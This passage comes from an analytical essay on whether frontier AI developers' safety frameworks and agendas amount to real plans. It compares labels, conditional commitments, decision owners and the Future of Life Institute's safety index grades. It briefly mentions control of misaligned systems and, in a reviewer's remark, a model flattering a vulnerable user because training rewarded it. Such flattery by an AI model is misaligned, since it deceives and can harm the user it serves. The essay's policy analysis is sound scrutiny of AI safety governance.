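An October 2025 follow-up on the same online forum also called the documents safety plans but doubted that they deserved the name. OpenAI listed robustness as one of its safeguards, meaning that users can't get dangerous help from a model because it refuses and resists jailbreaks. The follow-up objected that this is "a goal, not a plan", since OpenAI didn't explain how to build a model that nobody can jailbreak.

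This describes the safeguard fairly, but it assumes that a plan has to include the method. A company could state what a safeguard must achieve and what will happen if it falls short, and leave the method to its researchers. OpenAI partly does this by committing to have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. The bigger problem is that "can't" is a poor success criterion. Determined users will probably jailbreak any model eventually, so OpenAI's staff have to decide how much success by attackers to tolerate, and the description of robustness doesn't include a figure for that.

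### The argument over "responsible scaling policy"

The frameworks have no agreed name as a group either. After the Seoul summit of May 2024, some people in AI safety were calling all of them "responsible scaling policies", after Anthropic's document. In an online discussion of the summit, one commenter objected that this name assumes the policies are responsible, when governments and the public should be asking whether they are. The commenter preferred "voluntary safety commitments".

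Another participant thought this was far too broad. A company could promise enormous spending on alignment by 2026 without saying what it would do if a model became dangerous before then. That would be a voluntary commitment, and perhaps an excellent one, but it would have no red line. In this participant's view, a responsible scaling policy should limit training as well as release. It should also set red lines in advance, let the public examine a new policy before the company crosses a red line, and provide evidence that outsiders can check.

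The first commenter liked the list but pointed out that no existing document met this strict definition. If people relaxed it, the name would again cover almost any promise about future models.

"Plan" has the same problem. The person who started the discussion complained that hardly anyone checked what the documents said or whether companies followed them. People mostly said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety plans and other companies didn't. When the word is used that way, a company gets credit just for having a document.

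A third commenter suggested that readers fill the gaps differently because some trust the company more than others. Readers who trust it will treat an incomplete framework as a major step because they expect the company to complete it, while readers who don't will think the framework may be nearly worthless. The two groups could agree on every sentence in the framework and still disagree about whether the company has a plan.

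### What MIRI asked for in 2022

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was more precise about what it wanted. In August 2022, OpenAI published *Our approach to alignment research*. Later that year, Rob Bensinger of MIRI described the post as stating OpenAI's "current plan as an organization" and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their plans.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares disagreed with OpenAI's plan, which they summarised as using relatively unaligned AI to align AI. But they strongly supported publishing it, because writing a plan makes a company state its crucial assumptions in one place. The company can then spot contradictions and work out what else has to change when it changes an assumption. Outsiders can also compare the plans, and companies might compete to have the most sensible one.

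MIRI didn't ask for much detail, but a plan had to be much more concrete than a promise to build AGI and be conscientious about safety once it exists. It could branch where the company expected to learn something important later, and could be vague about sensitive steps, such as those that would reveal how to build more capable AI.

According to Bensinger, Yudkowsky's impression was that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plans, not even secret ones. One commenter thought MIRI should have asked the companies first. The commenter would have been very surprised to learn that they had done little strategic thinking, but less surprised if they had no agreed view or hadn't clearly written one down. This distinction is useful because outsiders can confirm that a document is missing much more easily than they can confirm that nobody has thought about the problem.

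DeepMind's 2025 agenda would meet most of MIRI's standard. Shah and colleagues set out five assumptions and explained what would follow if one of them failed. The agenda falls short mainly because DeepMind presented it as its researchers' views and not as the organisation's plan.

MIRI's standard is also easier to meet than the three-part definition, because MIRI made branches optional and didn't ask for a decision owner or a test of success. Another commentator, who also called OpenAI's post an "alignment plan", pointed out that OpenAI said it would push its ideas as far as possible and document why they succeed or fail, but not how it would recognise a failure. This matters because a model might appear aligned in every test and still be dangerous. So OpenAI's post can correctly be called a plan by MIRI's standard and a research agenda by the three-part definition.

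### Labels and contents

The table compares the labels with the contents. Its entry for Meta relies on evidence that the Future of Life Institute compiled in 2026.

| Document | Developer's words | Other people's words | Conditional actions | Decision owner | Success criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) | "Approach" | "Plan" (Bensinger) | None | None | None |
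| DeepMind, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) | "Approach", "roadmap" | "Research agenda" (Future of Life Institute), "safety plan" (Mowshowitz) | Mostly technical steps | None | Few thresholds |
| DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | "Framework", "a set of protocols" | "Safety plan" (Hastings-Woodhouse) | Yes, mainly on release | An "appropriate" council (2025) | Acceptable remaining risk |
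| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "Framework", "a living document" | "Safety plan" (Hastings-Woodhouse) | Yes, including a halt | Chief executive or a delegate | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | "Policy", "a public commitment" | "Safety plan" (Hastings-Woodhouse) | Yes, but delays depend on rivals | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A strong safety argument |
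| Anthropic, Frontier Safety Roadmap | "Roadmap", "not hard commitments" | "Public goals" (Future of Life Institute) | Discuss missed goals | None for missed goals | Yes, for some goals |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework (2026) | "Framework" | "Safety framework" (Future of Life Institute) | Develop or release with safeguards | Not specified | Undisclosed thresholds |

The developers' labels are fairly informative. Both documents called an "approach" have few parts of a plan, while the frameworks and Anthropic's policy have the most. Critics obscure this difference by using "safety plan" for both DeepMind's agenda and its framework. "Roadmap" is the developers' least informative label, because DeepMind uses it for exploratory research and Anthropic uses it for a list of dated goals.

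But a document can keep its label while its promises change. The Future of Life Institute traced one sentence through the versions of DeepMind's framework. In version 1, DeepMind "would put on hold further deployment or development" if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready. In version 2, the response "may involve" doing so. The institute found no such commitment in versions 3 and 3.1, although DeepMind still requires adequate security for a model's weights before development continues.

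Meta changed its instruction for a model at the critical level from "Stop" in its earlier framework to "Develop with Mitigations" in the 2026 version. Someone who checked only that both companies still had frameworks would have missed these changes.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The institute's AI Safety Index is the most systematic outside attempt to judge these documents. For the Summer 2026 edition, staff collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a 35-question survey, covering 37 indicators in six domains. Five companies answered the survey, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

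Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F. The panel included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who studies international AI governance at Oxford. Each expert used a written scale to grade the domains they knew about. The institute averaged the grades and kept individual grades confidential.

Existential Safety is the domain closest to the question of plans. It covers extreme risks from AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each received a D.

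Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the three highest-ranked companies. According to the Future of Life Institute, these companies ranked higher only because they had done more research and given more support to outside researchers. The institute counted 46 relevant safety publications since 2023 from Anthropic, 40 from DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta, four from Alibaba Cloud and none from the remaining four companies.

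Strategy is only one of four indicators in the domain. The others are monitoring of models inside the company, safety research, and support for outside research. The institute sets no weights for them, so two reviewers can agree about everything a company has done and still give it different grades. Suppose both would give a company an F for strategy (0 points), a D for monitoring (1), a B for research (3) and a C for outside support (2). A reviewer who weighs the four equally gets:

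(0 + 1 + 3 + 2) / 4 = 1.5

That is a D+. A reviewer who thinks strategy should count for half gets:

(0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × (1 + 3 + 2) / 3) = 1.0

That is a D, so the rise from D to D+ since the winter is weak evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI improved, especially as Trager was new to the panel. DeepMind also got the lowest grade of the three leaders, although it was the only one of them with a single research agenda in Arb Research's 2025 list. Publishing one evidently didn't help its grade much, but outsiders can't tell why without the individual grades.

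The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say about themselves and often can't tell a company with a poor strategy from one that discloses little. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the survey that it had an internal strategy for existential risk but hadn't published it. Its F may be right for a test of public documents, but it doesn't show that the company has no strategy. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, before OpenAI's pauses and its proposals on safety cases.

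### What the index requires of a strategy

The Future of Life Institute says in detail what it wants from a strategy for existential safety:

- **Alignment and control.** The company has a detailed agenda that is "highly likely to solve the core alignment and control problems" very soon. It can show that it would detect a misaligned system and keep it under control, and it has protocols for serious warning signs.
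- **The arrival of AGI.** The company has a detailed plan for the transition, with clear criteria for halting development or release. It also has a roadmap for defending itself against terrorists and states before its systems become critically dangerous.
- **Government after AGI.** The company explains how it or society would control superintelligence, and how it would stop insiders from using the technology to seize political power. It also says how people would share the benefits if AI caused mass unemployment.

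The institute uses the words at least as loosely as the developers do. It heads the part on alignment "plan" but asks for "agendas" there. In its notes on OpenAI, it says it found no explicit strategy, then calls one of the company's blog posts "its strategy". It has a separate column for a "quantitative safety plan", by which it means numerical limits on the chance that control or alignment fails. It found no such plan at any of the nine companies.

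These inconsistencies are mostly harmless, since the requirements are clear enough without the labels. The demand for an agenda that is highly likely to work is more of a problem, because a company can choose to name a decision owner or set a date, but it can't make a research problem solvable by writing a better document. A company whose research will probably fail could still have a complete plan in the three-part sense, provided it was committed to stopping if the research failed. Another company could satisfy the demand for a good agenda with excellent research and still not know what to do if that research failed.

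The requirements for halting criteria and warning protocols are much closer to the three-part definition. However, the institute grades safety frameworks mostly in another domain, where Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+ and DeepMind a C. Its reviewers there looked at thresholds, safeguards and who has authority, and criticised the power of OpenAI's leaders to override its safety advisers. The framework grades are therefore a better starting point than the D+ for judging which company comes closest to having a plan in the three-part sense. The D+ mostly reflects whether a company is ready for superintelligence, which is a harder question.

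Press reports tend to lose this distinction. Davies (2025) covered the winter edition in *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches' and no tech firm has AI superintelligence safety plan*. The article says that the companies lack credible plans, but the headline leaves out "credible". In the summer, NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* described all nine companies as "failing" on existential threats, although three had received a D or D+. It also quoted Mistral, the French developer that came last, which objected that the index didn't suit its way of developing models. Mistral releases its models for anyone to download and modify. Its complaint may be fair for some indicators, but a developer that can't recall a model after release has, if anything, more reason to say beforehand what would stop it from releasing one.

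### Which disagreements are about words

The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested a way to find out whether a dispute is merely verbal. The two sides stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree.

Under this test, developers and critics mostly agree about whether frameworks are plans. Hastings-Woodhouse says that the 2024 versions didn't specify tests or scores, and the companies admitted at the time that the science of testing was immature. The two sides also mostly agree about DeepMind's agenda. The Future of Life Institute says it isn't a strategy that explains how DeepMind will ensure control, and Shah and colleagues call it only a roadmap. Shah also says it makes no sense to have a plan, in the sense this community uses the word, but he accepts forecasting risks and preparing for them, so this disagreement is partly about the word too.

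Other disagreements would remain even if developers and critics used the words consistently. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute argued that interpretability can't be a company's main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". Another thought alignment couldn't be either, since a model that flatters a vulnerable user may be doing what its training rewarded. A third judged Anthropic's plan for reducing risk "sensible but entirely inadequate", a criticism that a better title or clearer layout wouldn't answer.

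The argument about pausing is also about substance. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that companies had backed away from commitments to release new systems only with suitable safeguards. Anthropic doesn't deny that it changed its promise to pause, but thinks it had good reason. Both sides agree on what the old and new policies say.

Most of these critics judge developers by a standard that the critics have stated. Hastings-Woodhouse gave hers in a few lines, and MIRI included an example of a plan that would be too vague. The 2025 follow-up is less clear, because its writer adopted her test but also objected to a missing method. The Future of Life Institute's standard is the longest and the hardest to apply, since its reviewers choose their own weights. One of them, David Krueger, told the institute that the lack of progress towards "credible AI Safety plans" was "scandalous", but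 he didn't say what would make a plan credible.

A developer could reasonably reply that the index sets an impossible standard, because nobody can write an agenda that is highly likely to solve alignment soon. The Future of Life Institute thinks a company's strategy should be as sophisticated as its ambitions and timelines require, and several of these companies expect to build AGI within two to five years. If they are right about the timing and nobody can yet write such an agenda, critics will see a reason to slow down, though developers may instead expect less of the document.
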